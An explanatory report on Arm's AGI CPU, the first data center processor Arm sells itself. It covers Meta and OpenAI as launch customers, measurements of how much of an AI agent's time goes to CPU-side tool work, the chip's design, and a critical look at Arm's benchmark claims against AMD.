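# Meta and OpenAI as launch customers for Arm's AGI CPU

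## What did Arm announce in March 2026, and who signed up?

Arm Holdings is a British company that designs computer processors. For more than 35 years it has licensed its designs to other companies, which turn them into chips for phones, cars and data centers. On 24 March 2026 Arm launched the first processor it sells itself, the Arm AGI CPU, a central processing unit for data centers that run artificial intelligence. The two best-known buyers are Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

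Meta and OpenAI have quite different roles in the project, though headlines often treat them as equals. In its launch release, Arm called Meta its lead partner and co-developer, with a commitment to work together on several generations of the chip. The next paragraph of the release listed OpenAI alphabetically among eight other customers. The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* (2026) describes Meta as the first company to have asked Arm for a finished chip, with OpenAI "right behind it". That may well be the order in which they asked, but it doesn't show how many chips either will take.

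### From designs to finished chips

Arm owns an instruction set, the list of basic operations that a processor can carry out and that all its software must use. It also designs cores, the units inside a processor that carry out those instructions. A licensee pays a fee for access to the designs and later a royalty on every chip it ships. These two streams still made up all of Arm's revenue from April to June 2026. Arm reported $715 million in royalties and $574 million in licence and other revenue on its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

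Arm introduced Neoverse, its family of server designs, only in 2018. Mohamed Awad, the head of Arm's cloud business, told investors at Arm's launch-day session that before Neoverse, a company that wanted to make a server chip got "a big document and a phone number" and had to engineer most of the rest. Neoverse gave such companies ready-made cores, and Amazon's Graviton server chips soon followed.

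In 2023 Arm added a second product, the Compute Subsystem (CSS). In Ben Thompson's *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas About Selling Chips*, Haas compared separate designs to loose Lego bricks and a CSS to the boxed set for the Statue of Liberty. Arm connects and tests the designs before delivering them. Haas estimated that a CSS contains about 95% of the designs that go into a chip. The licensee adds the rest, such as the controllers for memory and for links to other devices, and takes the result to a manufacturer. Awad told investors that the first CSS customer estimated it had saved about 80 person-years of engineering. Another had a working chip running Linux less than 18 months after Arm delivered the subsystem. Microsoft's Cobalt processors are also based on a CSS.

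The finished chip is the third way to buy Arm's technology. Meta was discussing a CSS licence with Arm when it asked Arm to build the whole processor. Arm asked whether it could sell the chip to others, and Meta agreed, which is why OpenAI can buy it.

Jason Child, Arm's chief financial officer, gave investors a simplified example of what Arm earns by each route on a $1,000 data center chip. If the maker has licensed Arm's core designs, the royalty is about 5%, or $50. With a CSS, the royalty roughly doubles, to $100. If Arm sells the chip itself, it receives $1,000 and makes about $500 in gross profit. Child put yearly data center CPU sales at $24 billion, so even if every one of those CPUs used a CSS, a 10% royalty would bring Arm only $2.4 billion a year.

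The $500 assumes a gross margin of 50%, which Arm doesn't expect to reach with its first chip. On the July call, management spoke of a margin in the high 30s or low 40s, rising to 50% over a couple of years as Arm takes over work that an outside chip-design firm now does. After the next quarterly call, AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings* put the expected range at 30% to 40%. On Child's $1,000 chip, Arm would then make $300 to $400, still three or four times the CSS royalty.

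Arm now competes with companies that pay it for designs. *ARM is selling entire processors for the first time*, from heise online, reports that Qualcomm, a large licensee, complained of such plans as early as 2024. Reporters asked about this at the launch-day press session, which Arm (2026) transcribed. Haas answered that the market was very large and underserved, and that customers who preferred a licence or a CSS could keep buying one. Asked whether Arm's own chip designers would see new designs before licensees did, he said that "nobody is going to get anything any earlier internally".

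Licensees have not left Arm so far. In a single quarter, Arm signed three new agreements for broad access to its designs and four more CSS licences, according to AlphaSense's summary of the autumn call. But chip projects run for years, and most of these customers had built their products around Arm long before it became a rival, so two or three quarters of signings are weak evidence of what they will do long term.

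### CPUs, accelerators and the three jobs

A CPU is a general-purpose processor. A server CPU may have a hundred or more cores, each able to run a long, varied sequence of instructions and branch depending on the data. Operating systems, databases and web services all need this. An accelerator, such as one of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Meta's own MTIA chips, devotes most of its area to circuits that perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training and running an AI model consists largely of such arithmetic, so accelerators do most of it and account for most of the spending.

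In practice, accelerators such as GPUs still need a CPU to receive requests, prepare the data, send it to them, schedule the next job and pass on the result. Haas told Thompson that he has had to explain this to investors, some of whom asked, "Can't the GPU run by itself?"

That is the work of the head node, the first of three jobs that Awad distinguished in *AI agents are changing what CPU performance means* in autumn 2026. The CPU usually sits in the same server as a group of accelerators. Because the accelerators cost far more than the CPU, a good head node keeps their idle time to a minimum.

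The second job is to act as a general cloud server, running websites, databases, search and the many small services behind an app. Most of this work existed before generative AI. Awad measures it by how quickly and predictably the server handles each action.

The agentic CPU is the newest of the three. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in a loop. It plans a step, calls a tool or runs code, reads the result and plans again. The model itself runs on accelerators, but the code, the tools and the record of what the agent has done need a separate computer. At the press session, Awad described dense racks of CPUs next to the accelerators, dispatching jobs to them. The key measure of such a rack is how many of these tasks it can run at once without slowing down.

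Arm's list of uses for the chip has changed. On launch day, Awad's third category was the data center's "control plane", meaning the applications and networking devices that must handle the traffic agents create. In June 2026, *From host node to heterogeneous rack*, by his colleague Satadal Bhattacharjee, divided the head node's work in two, according to whether the accelerators are reading a prompt or generating the answer, and left out the general cloud server. The categories are loose because the same chip can do all of these jobs, and a buyer may well use it for more than one.

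### The launch

Arm presented the chip at its own event, Arm Everywhere, in San Francisco. The processor has up to 136 cores. Arm has no factories, so the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometer process. Arm doesn't sell servers either, and its launch partners for those were ASRock Rack, Lenovo, Quanta Computer and Supermicro. Early systems were available immediately, with wider supply due in the second half of 2026. Haas acknowledged at the press session that data center customers buy whole racks rather than chips, and said that Arm would leave the racks to these partners.

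The name caused some confusion because AGI commonly stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people across the full range of intellectual tasks. Here it is best read as a brand name. The launch release describes the product as a data center processor for agentic workloads, and heise online likewise took it to be a chip for orchestrating AI agents. When a reporter asked how much to read into the name, Haas talked about AI spreading everywhere and CPUs being "table stakes", and said that a name at the intersection of the two "just felt right". He did not offer the usual definition of AGI. Awad went somewhat further. According to Briefly's *Arm rolls its own 136-core AGI CPU to chase AI hype train*, he told the technology site The Register that the CPU would be "fundamental to ultimately achieving AGI", which is a claim about CPUs in general.

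### Who signed up

Meta (2026) confirmed that it is lead partner and co-developer and will develop several generations of CPUs with Arm. No other company at the launch described a role in the design.

The eight customers in the second rank are Cerebras, Cloudflare, F5, OpenAI, Positron, Rebellions, SAP and SK Telecom. According to Arm's release, all of them are deploying the chip, though for different reasons. Cerebras, Positron and Rebellions make AI accelerators and need a CPU to go with them. Rebellions, a South Korean company, had a server at the event that uses the Arm chip as the head node for several Rebellions accelerators. SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone operator, plans to use the Arm and Rebellions chips together in its AI data centers.

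SAP, Cloudflare and F5 are closer to ordinary server customers, and Awad told investors what each lacked. SAP, the German business software company, had moved its HANA database to Amazon's Arm-based servers and liked the result. Some of its data has to stay in its own data centers, partly because of European rules, but SAP can't buy Amazon's chips to use there. Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that speeds up and protects websites, but is too small to design a processor. F5 sells networking and security appliances. Its cheaper models could use Arm chips but its faster ones could not, so it had to maintain two versions of its software.

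OpenAI doesn't quite fit either description. It runs AI models at a very large scale, and it said at the launch that the chip would play a role in coordinating that work.

Some customers' statements are firmer than others. In Awad's launch post, *Announcing Arm AGI CPU*, SK Telecom's technology chief describes infrastructure that includes the chip, and Rebellions says it is delivering servers built around it. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, calls Arm's move "a positive step for the ecosystem" but mentions no purchase. For some of the eight customers, then, the main evidence that they will deploy the chip is Arm's own statement.

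On the July earnings call Haas also sorted a few of the customers by job, using categories that an analyst had taken from Arm's competitor AMD. He placed Cerebras and OpenAI largely under head nodes, and Meta and Cloudflare under agentic work and general-purpose servers. I'd be wrong to treat

 these labels as fixed, since on launch day he had said that Meta's head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, talked about using the chip as a head node.

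The third group is the largest and has committed to the least. Arm advertised the support of more than 50 companies, but these include Meta, all eight customers, TSMC and three of the four server builders, so they are not 50 additional buyers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are also on the list. All four have their own Arm-based CPUs, and none announced an order. Amazon's James Hamilton wrote about the success of Graviton. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised a partnership of nearly two decades without mentioning the new chip. Google's Amin Vahdat described Google's Axion processors, then mentioned the new chip in general terms. These companies have reason to welcome the launch even if they never buy the chip, because more Arm servers in use means more software written for Arm.

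In June 2026, Awad's *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure joins the Arm AGI CPU ecosystem as agentic AI* also listed the cloud company Verda as a customer and announced that Oracle's cloud division was becoming one, although Oracle's own executive said only that it was "excited to explore" what the chip could do.

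## Why do AI companies need more CPUs?

### One bug, from report to fix

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop adds sales tax twice to some orders. A CPU first starts a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own copy of the shop's code, so that a bad command can't damage anything outside it. A CPU also receives the programmer's message, converts it into tokens (the fragments of text that a language model handles) and passes them to the accelerators, which run the model. The model generates new tokens one after another. It might start with some reasoning about where the fault lies and then produce a tool call, a short structured instruction to search the code for the word "tax".

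The accelerators can't carry out that instruction. A CPU runs the search, adds the matching lines to the conversation and sends it back to the accelerators, which start generating again. This may repeat several times as the agent opens files. Then the model generates a corrected line of code, a CPU writes it to the file, and the model generates an instruction to run the shop's tests. Testing is often the heaviest step for the CPU, which may compile the program, start a test database and run hundreds of checks on several cores. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the model and the loop continues. Once the tests pass, the model generates a summary and a CPU sends it to the programmer.

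*Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) records this loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On software problems, the agents typically searched and read first, then edited files and ran commands. The conversation grew with every round, but the accelerators could reuse most of their earlier calculations, so generating new tokens took 91% to 99% of the model's time.

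The CPU's side of the loop is much more varied. According to Arm's *Hot Chips 2026*, running code needs fast individual cores, retrieving information puts load on memory, and many tool calls also use storage and the network.

Most rounds of the loop happen without a person. In the coding sessions from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that *TraceLab* (2026) analyzes, 88% of the model's turns responded to a tool result. On average, a generation took about 13 seconds and a tool call about 18, but tool call times varied widely. With Claude, 70% of tool calls finished in under a second and made up less than 1% of all tool time. Only 4.9% of calls took more than a minute, but they accounted for 92% of the time.

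Some of those long calls involve little CPU work. One tool waits for the user to answer a question. Another starts a second agent, which spends much of its time on accelerators. Time spent in tool calls therefore overstates CPU work, sometimes by a lot.

### The 42% and the 90.6%

Arm has used two figures for the CPU's share of the loop. In his June post about Oracle, Awad cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that CPU-driven tool use takes 42% of execution time in agentic coding. He gave no details of the agents, models or method. Bhattacharjee, in *The agentic inflection point* (2026), lists 90.6% as the share of "agentic latency from CPU ops" and credits Georgia Tech, citing a TechSpot news article.

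The higher figure comes from Raj, Wang and Krishna's *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (2025). They timed five kinds of agent on a server with a 48-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia B200 GPU, and reported that tool processing took "up to" 90.6% of the total time. Bhattacharjee omitted "up to". The maximum came from a system that answers questions by searching a 305-gigabyte collection of documents. It used an exact search, which is slow but accurate, and the collection was too big for the GPU's memory, so the CPU did the searching. The search took six to eight seconds per question, while the model needed less than half a second to write the answer.

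That is a real workload, but it isn't much like fixing a bug. The coding agent in the same study spent between 43.8% and 78.7% of its time running code, depending on the set of programming problems. Other agents spent some of their "CPU" time waiting for remote servers, as when a mathematics agent called the online service WolframAlpha and a chemistry agent searched for and downloaded research papers. Intel also had an interest in the result, since Raj did the work during an internship there and Wang is an Intel employee.

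Other measurements are mostly lower. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) ran the same 11 coding tasks through ten agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. Yuan and colleagues ran Claude Code with two mid-sized open models, Gemma and Qwen, on five sets of tasks. One of these researchers also works at Intel, so an Intel connection doesn't guarantee a high figure. The lowest share comes from *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), which gave models a simple sandbox for a broad mix of tasks.

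| Source | Work measured | Share of time in tools |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, quoted by Awad | Agentic coding | 42% |
| Raj and colleagues | Answering questions from documents | 84.5–90.6% |
| Raj and colleagues | Programming problems | 43.8–78.7% |
| Hong | Coding tasks in ten frameworks | about 22–43% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Data, web, coding and terminal tasks | 2–29% |
| *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* | Mixed tasks with a DeepSeek model | 2.3% |

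These shares depend on the speed of the model as much as on the work of the CPU, because a slower model lowers the tools' share. The surrounding software also matters. On identical tasks, one of Hong's frameworks started 117 new programs per tool call and another started three. For bug-fixing, the closest comparisons are probably Hong's range and the maximum of 17.7% that Yuan and colleagues found on a benchmark of real software problems. SemiAnalysis's 42% is therefore plausible for some coding agents, but it's near the top of what others have measured on this kind of task.

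### What happens when accelerators get faster

If the 42% figure is accurate, a task that lasts 100 seconds spends 58 seconds on the accelerators and 42 on tools, which run on the CPU. If new accelerators run the model twice as fast, the 58 seconds become 29 and the whole task takes 71. The CPU's share rises to 42/71, or about 59%, although the CPU does the same work. Even with an infinitely fast accelerator, the task would still take 42 seconds. If the CPU's share starts at 17.7% instead, doubling the accelerators' speed raises it to only about 30%.

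A larger share alone doesn't require more CPUs, but keeping the faster accelerators busy does. The accelerators can now serve twice as many tasks an hour, and each task still needs 42 seconds of tool use, so the CPUs have twice as much work.

In the SemiAnalysis report *CPUs are Back*, Wong and Patel (2026) expect this to continue because accelerators are improving their performance per watt much faster than CPUs. They cite the Fairwater data centers that Microsoft built for OpenAI, where a 48-megawatt building of CPUs and storage supports 295 megawatts of GPUs, a ratio of about one to six. They think the next generation of GPUs may need proportionally more CPU power.

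Cheaper models also make CPUs a larger share of the bill. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that solve at least half of a standard set of terminal tasks. The lowest price fell from $4.50 per million tokens for models released in November 2025 to about 11 cents for those released in July 2026, while Amazon's price for renting CPUs barely changed. In the paper's tests on a harder set of tasks, CPU and memory made up 16% of the total cost with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, 34% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74% with GPT-6 Luna.

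### Waiting tasks can share cores

These percentages do not translate directly into orders for chips. In Hong's recordings, CPU use came in short bursts and fell almost to zero while the agent waited for the model, but a typical sandbox reserves its cores and memory for the whole task. Agents can share a CPU. In the simplest case, described by Li and colleagues, two agents that each need a CPU every other second take turns on one.

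By the same reasoning, a hundred agents that spend 42% of their time in tools need 42 cores on average if each tool keeps one core busy, but many tools don't. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of raising an Intel processor's clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz. If the cores had been calculating all the time, the work should have run about 2.2 times as fast. With one agent it ran 1.154 times as fast, which suggests that only about a quarter of the measured time depended on clock speed. With eight agents at once it ran 1.341 times as fast, which suggests that a little under half did. The chip was a model for local use, so the proportions may differ in a data center.

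The gaps between requests are even longer. Users in *TraceLab* took a median of 1.4 minutes to send the next request, but the average was almost 47 minutes because some people leave a session open for hours. A company that reserves cores during these gaps pays for a lot of idle hardware.

TideSand, the system that Li and colleagues built, delays a tool call until enough cores are free. The agent can't distinguish this delay from a slow model. The system can also move a waiting sandbox's memory to disk. On the same machines, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tasks as fixed reservations did. This comparison somewhat overstates TideSand's advantage, because fixed reservation is the most wasteful arrangement and some companies have already abandoned it. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, for example, lets its sandboxes claim more capacity than a machine has. Compared with systems of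 that kind, TideSand's main advantage was that tool calls ran at their proper speed.

Agents can share CPU cores only if their bursts of CPU use don't overlap too often. When Raj and colleagues doubled the number of coding tasks running at once from 64 to 128, the average model call on an Nvidia H200 GPU slowed by only 6%, but the average command took 53% longer on an Intel CPU and 94% longer on Nvidia's Grace CPU. A crowded CPU also distorts the timings that an agent relies on when it is trying to make a program faster. So companies that run many agents need more cores, but far fewer than if each agent had its own set.

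### Arm's fourfold forecast

At the launch, Arm forecast that data centers will need more than four times today's CPU capacity per gigawatt. The release gives no date for this, and a footnote describes the forecast only as "Based on estimates". According to The Next Platform, Haas calculated that a one-gigawatt AI data center now contains about 30 million CPU cores and will need at least 120 million with agents, partly because agents will query models at more than 15 times the rate of people using chatbots. But more queries also mean more work for the accelerators, so the query rate can't explain why each gigawatt should have four times as many CPU cores.

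The number is also hard to fit within a gigawatt. Arm's air-cooled rack design has 8,160 cores and draws 36 kilowatts, so 120 million cores would fill about 14,700 racks and use roughly 530 megawatts, more than half of the site's power. Burke (2026) made the same objection in *Arm's $15 Billion CPU Opportunity Hinges on Agentic Data Center Design*, two days after the launch. He calculated that there would be about seven CPU servers for every GPU server, and wondered whether the forecast reflected the particular needs of Meta's recommendation systems. His employer, Futurum, works for many technology companies.

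Haas's figure for today is easier to accept. Thirty million cores in the same racks would use about 130 megawatts, which is close to the share at Fairwater, where the CPU and storage building uses 14% of the combined power, or 140 megawatts per gigawatt. The comparison is rough because some of that power runs storage and the head nodes are in the GPU building. Later chips may use less power per core, which would make the fourfold figure less extreme.

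Ben Bajarin, an analyst enthusiastic about CPUs for agents, arrived at a much smaller share. *Secret Agent CPU* (Bajarin, 2026) models a one-gigawatt site where agents leave the GPUs idle for 12% to 22% of their model-serving time. Giving 5% of the power to separate CPU racks raises token output by about 2% and cuts the cost per token by 3.7%. At around 10% of the power, the benefit disappears because the CPUs have displaced too many GPUs. These are also estimates, and they leave out the head nodes, but even with generous allowances, the CPU share is far below half the site.

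Arm has a financial interest in a high forecast. Arm's *AI data center CPU demand*, an article aimed partly at investors, says the company earns money "across every new core deployed to support AI workloads". That is too broad, since Arm earns no royalty on Intel and AMD's x86 cores. By May, Bhattacharjee was citing Haas's estimate as "4x" growth in CPU demand, without the words "per gigawatt".

### Shortages and higher prices

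The trouble companies have had buying CPUs is better evidence that demand has grown. In February 2026, before Arm's launch, Wong and Patel reported that the leading AI developers were running out of CPUs and competing with cloud companies for ordinary x86 servers. Intel had unexpectedly used up its stock, was planning to raise its Xeon server chip prices, and was shifting factory capacity from PC chips to server chips. TrendForce's *2026 Agentic AI Wave* likewise reported that Intel and AMD planned price increases by the end of March.

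Wong and Patel link much of the developers' CPU shortage to training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from a score. If the task is to write a program, CPUs compile and test every attempt. Training therefore runs huge numbers of copies of the loop from the tax example before any customer has used the model.

Agents are only one cause of the shortage. Wong and Patel also describe cloud companies retiring millions of Intel servers from the pandemic years and buying newer ones to save power, although Burke (2026) wrote in February that agents and reinforcement learning, rather than the normal replacement of old servers, were behind the shortage. Supply matters too, and Intel had not expected the surge in demand. Rising prices therefore confirm that CPUs became scarce in early 2026, but they can't show whether AI will need twice as many or four times as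 many.

Later statements point the same way but are more promotional. In May, AMD, which sells server CPUs, told customers in *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026) that agents require entire new racks of CPU servers, not just a few extra CPUs beside the GPUs. According to Digital Today, Haas said people had thought Arm too optimistic in March when it forecast a CPU market of more than $120 billion within five years, but had since changed their minds. By August, FactSet (2026) was discussing a claimed market of more than $200 billion by 2030.

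The cloud companies' choices are harder to interpret. Amazon's James Hamilton said in Arm's launch release that Graviton chips supplied most of the computing capacity Amazon's cloud added in 2025, and Awad later said its customers were asking for more. Google now uses its Axion chip as the head node for its newest AI accelerators. Axion replaced x86 CPUs there, so the change put Arm-based chips in more of Google's servers without necessarily increasing the number of CPUs.

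## What is the chip, and how does it compare with x86 processors?

### Two chiplets and 136 cores

The Arm AGI CPU consists of two smaller chips, called chiplets, in one package. Each has 70 Neoverse V3 cores and about 50 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm details AGI server CPU with two 70-core N3P chiplets*, which covers Arm's August 2026 talk at Hot Chips, a yearly chip design conference. The largest version of the CPU uses 136 of the 140 cores. The other four are probably spares, which chipmakers often include so that they can still sell a chip with a small manufacturing fault.

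AMD, Intel and Nvidia put the cores on some chiplets and the connections to memory and other devices on others. Arm's chip has two chiplets, each with cores, connections to other devices and half of the memory channels. A core gets data faster from the memory attached to its own chiplet, because data from the other half has to cross a link between the two. The link carries 2 terabytes per second in total, or about 1 in each direction. It shouldn't become a bottleneck, since the memory on one side can supply only 0.42 terabytes per second.

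Arm's product brief lists three versions. The first has all 136 cores. The second has 128 and is designed for the lowest total cost of ownership. The third has 64, which gives each core about twice the memory bandwidth. All three have a TDP of 300 watts, although this is a preset within a range.

### What the design does for agents

A server may have to run hundreds of sandboxes like the one in the sales tax example. The number of cores limits how many of them can compile or test code at once. Ravi Malhotra, who directs solutions architecture for Arm's cloud AI business, suggested one or two agents per core for software development, as 陶 reported in *智能体AI重写CPU考卷* (2026) for the Chinese technology site IT168. At that ratio, a 136-core chip would support 136 to 272 coding agents. With more agents per core, responses may take longer than the operator has promised. Personal assistants mostly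 make short calls to websites and databases, so more of them can share a core.

Each core runs one thread, or sequence of instructions, at a time, while AMD's EPYC server cores can run two. The second thread uses parts of the core that the first leaves idle, which increases the core's total output but slows each thread when both are busy. Arm describes its cores as "dedicated" and argues that this reduces contention under heavy load. Another agent's test suite can't use part of an agent's core while that agent is running on it, though the two still compete for memory and shared cache. The benefit is smaller when most agents are waiting for the model, because there is then little work for a second thread to slow down.

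All the cores can run at 3.2 gigahertz at once, and a single core in the 64-core version can reach 3.7. Single-core speed matters most for the long tool calls, which took up nearly all the tool time in the coding sessions described earlier. Some of that work, such as the last step of building a program, can't be divided among cores, so extra cores don't speed it up.

A CPU spends much of its time waiting for memory. Arm puts the delay at under 100 nanoseconds, but even that is up to 320 clock cycles at 3.2 gigahertz. Compilers and databases access memory in hard-to-predict patterns, so they often have to wait. Each core has 2 megabytes of private cache, a small, fast memory for data it is likely to need again, and all the cores share another 128 megabytes.

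Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver per second. The chip's 12 memory channels provide 844.8 gigabytes per second of bandwidth with the fastest supported modules, DDR5-8800. That is 6.2 gigabytes per second for each of the 136 cores, which Arm rounds to 6. This bandwidth helps when many agents search large document collections at once, or when a head node has to prepare data for several accelerators. But in August, Tom's Hardware noted that DDR5-8800 modules had not yet reached the market. With DDR5-6400, the bandwidth per core would fall to about 4.5 gigabytes per second.

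*Arm vs x86 CPUs for agentic AI infrastructure*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, treats memory bandwidth per core as a better predictor of agent performance than core count or clock speed, and claims that this bandwidth limits every step of the CPU's work. That claim is too strong. In the Intel clock speed experiment described earlier, a faster clock made eight simultaneous agents run 1.34 times as fast. If memory bandwidth had limited every step, the faster clock would have made almost no difference.

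Memory capacity may matter as much as bandwidth. One CPU supports up to 6 terabytes of memory, or about 44 gigabytes per core. That is enough to keep many sandboxes in memory while their agents wait for the model to respond, instead of moving them to disk and back.

The chip also has 96 PCIe lanes, which connect it to accelerators, network cards and storage. An accelerator usually takes 16 lanes, so a CPU acting as a head node could serve six at full width, or fewer if some lanes go to storage. The lanes also support CXL, a standard for adding memory outside the usual slots.

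### What September added

In September 2026, Arm announced another server product, the Neoverse CSS N4, together with news about AGI CPU customers. The N4 is a new Compute Subsystem, not a second AGI CPU. Awad called it Arm's most configurable Compute Subsystem so far in *Arm expands AI infrastructure for the agentic era with AGI CPU*.

According to *Arm expands AI chip push with Neoverse CSS N4 and AGI CPU* (Patrizio, 2026), Neoverse CSS N4 allows up to 128 cores on one die and supports next-generation LPDDR6 memory and PCIe 7 device connections. Arm claims up to twice the performance of the older CSS N3 and 1.25 times the performance per watt. If both figures apply to the same chip, it uses 1.6 times as much power as CSS N3, so much of the extra speed comes from a bigger chip.

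For buyers of the AGI CPU, the N4 is mainly an alternative. A company with enough engineers can license a newer design and adapt it, while the AGI CPU still uses V3 cores. Arm has also committed to successors for the AGI CPU, and The Next Platform reports that Arm plans a new one every year.

### How many fit in a rack

Arm prefers to compare whole racks, arguing in its description of the reference server that a single server no longer defines performance. Each of these servers is a thin blade with two CPUs, and 30 blades fill the air-cooled rack of 8,160 cores. The rack's power limit is 36 kilowatts, though a working rack may well use less. At 300 watts each, the 60 CPUs account for half of that limit. The other 18 kilowatts have to cover memory, network cards, storage, fans and losses in the power supplies, plus whatever margin the operator wants.

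Supermicro's largest liquid-cooled rack has 336 CPUs and 45,696 cores. The CPUs account for about 101 of the rack's 200 kilowatts. Supermicro also offers a rack with 152 CPUs. In October, Arm (2026) described a rack with 128 CPUs, shown at the Open Compute Project's yearly summit.

| Rack | CPUs | Cores | CPU power | Rack power | Rack watts per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled | 60 | 8,160 | 18 kW | 36 kW | 4.4 |
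| Liquid-cooled, 21-inch | 128 | 17,408 | 38 kW | – | – |
| Liquid-cooled, medium | 152 | 20,672 | 46 kW | – | – |
| Liquid-cooled, largest | 336 | 45,696 | 101 kW | 200 kW | 4.4 |

The largest rack has 5.6 times as many cores as the air-cooled one and needs 5.6 times as much power. Liquid cooling saves floor space and shortens the cables between servers, but by these figures it doesn't let an operator run more cores per megawatt. If a site is short of power, the choice of rack matters much less than the choice of CPU.

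At the launch, Arm claimed "more than 2x" the performance per rack of x86 systems. Awad said this was mainly because each Arm core does more work and x86 cores slow down as they compete for memory. According to the footnotes to his post, the figure came from Arm's internal estimates. xpu.pub, an analyst's site, noted at the time that Arm had supplied neither standard benchmark results nor systems for others to test.

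### The October tests against AMD

Arm published more evidence in October 2026, comparing its chip with AMD's EPYC 9755. *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack* (Uko, 2026) reports that Arm's chip led by an average of 20% per chip across seven agentic workloads, and by nearly twofold per rack in a modelled comparison. Arm developed the method with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI.

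The method combines component tests, which measure a single piece of software such as a web server, a database or the program that serves a model, with end-to-end tests, which measure an agent doing a whole task. Malhotra argued that both are necessary because component results don't show how the pieces behave when an agent uses them together. The end-to-end tests also have to balance how many agents a CPU runs against how quickly each one finishes, so running a thousand agents doesn't count if each takes too long.

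HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Arm bemutatta új AGI CPU-ját* (2026) gives four of the seven results per chip:

| Workload | What it does | Arm AGI CPU against EPYC 9755 |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | Sorts text into categories | 97% faster |
| SWE-bench | Fixes bugs from real software projects | 13% faster |
| Milvus | Finds stored items similar to a query | 5% slower |
| MySQL | Stores and retrieves database records | 12% slower |

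The 20% average depends heavily on fastText. If it is a simple average, the lead on the other six workloads averages only about 7%. If Arm used a geometric average, which reduces the influence of extreme results, that figure is about 10%. SWE-bench, where the lead was 13%, is probably the best single guide for a coding agent.

AMD's win on Milvus may be due to its wider vector units. Milvus finds similar items by comparing long lists of numbers, and the 512-bit units in AMD's Zen 5 cores can process more numbers in one step than the two 128-bit units in Arm's cores. "Agentic" work includes ordinary computing like this, some of which suits x86 chips very well.

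Malhotra advised against giving any type of agent a fixed weight and told customers to look at the results closest to their own use. That's sensible, but the headline figure is an average of seven workloads, which also gives each one a fixed weight. A company that runs mostly databases would see a loss per chip, while one that classifies huge amounts of text would see a gain far above 20%.

Arm's chip also cut the time needed to create a sandbox by up to 45% compared with another AMD chip, the EPYC 9965. *Arm fits up to 23 AGI CPU servers into a 24 kW rack* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports this result. Faster creation could help a company that trains models by reinforcement learning and starts huge numbers of short-lived sandboxes. It would help much less with the tax bug, because one sandbox lasts for the whole repair.

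### How independent were the tests?

Arm called the results "independent Arm AGI CPU benchmarks" in its account of the October summit. The independent part was a report by the analysis firm Signal65. But according to HardverFokusz.hu, Signal65 ran no hardware tests of its own, so the measurements very likely came from Arm. Signal65 checked them and explained how they lead to the rack figure.

Signal65 has done more hands-on work for other comparisons. For *Improving AI Inference with AMD EPYC Host CPUs* (2026), it tested two GPU servers that differed mainly in their CPUs. Ryan Shrout, the firm's president and a former Intel marketing manager, wrote after Arm's launch that the twofold claim would need a lot of third-party validation. The October report provides some of that, but a tester with its own servers could also check whether the AMD system was configured correctly and how much power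 each machine actually used.

The tests are more relevant because Meta and OpenAI helped devise the method, and both know from daily use which jobs keep their CPUs busy. A method devised by Arm alone could easily have favoured workloads that no large customer cares about.

The tests are also less independent because Meta, OpenAI and Fujitsu all have reasons to welcome a good result. Meta co-developed the chip, OpenAI is a customer, and Fujitsu designs Arm-based processors itself. The chip's largest lead was on fastText, which Meta's researchers created. But it lost by 12% on MySQL, which Meta also uses heavily. The losses suggest that Arm and its partners didn't simply select tests the chip would win.

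AMD and Intel also have agentic benchmarks, with different workloads and different ways of combining the results. In *Agentic AI*, AMD describes choosing its workloads with customers and partners, much as Arm did. When 彦秋 asked about this in *用AGI CPU切入智能体AI基础设施，Arm押注“机架效率”的胜负手* (2026), Malhotra answered that Arm was offering a method and a starting point for the industry, and that a new agent benchmark appears almost every week or two. Until the companies agree on a benchmark, each can choose one that suits its own chip, so buyers can best protect themselves by running their own software on both Arm and x86 chips.

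### From 20% per chip to twofold per rack

The step from 20% to nearly 100% comes from power. xpu.pub gives the EPYC 9755 a TDP of 500 watts, so five of Arm's chips fit in the power budget of three of AMD's. Multiplying the lead per chip by the ratio of the two TDPs gives

1.2 × 500 / 300 = 2.0

which almost exactly matches the published average of 1.99. Arm's lead per rack is therefore mostly a claim about energy use.

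The match is partly a coincidence, though, because the rack model counts servers, and a server contains much more than CPUs. The assumed rack has 24 kilowatts of power and holds either 13 AMD servers of 1,700 watts each or 21 to 23 Arm servers. The rack advantage is 1.2 × 21/13, or 1.94, with 21 Arm servers, and 2.12 with 23.

That leaves between about 960 and 1,140 watts for each Arm server, depending on whether the model includes a reserve within the 24 kilowatts. If each server has two CPUs, the AMD chips account for 1,000 of the 1,700 watts and everything else for 700. In an Arm server, the CPUs account for 600 watts, which leaves roughly 360 to 540 for everything else. So the model seems either to include a saving for Arm outside the CPUs as well, or to be based on the CPUs using less than their TDP.

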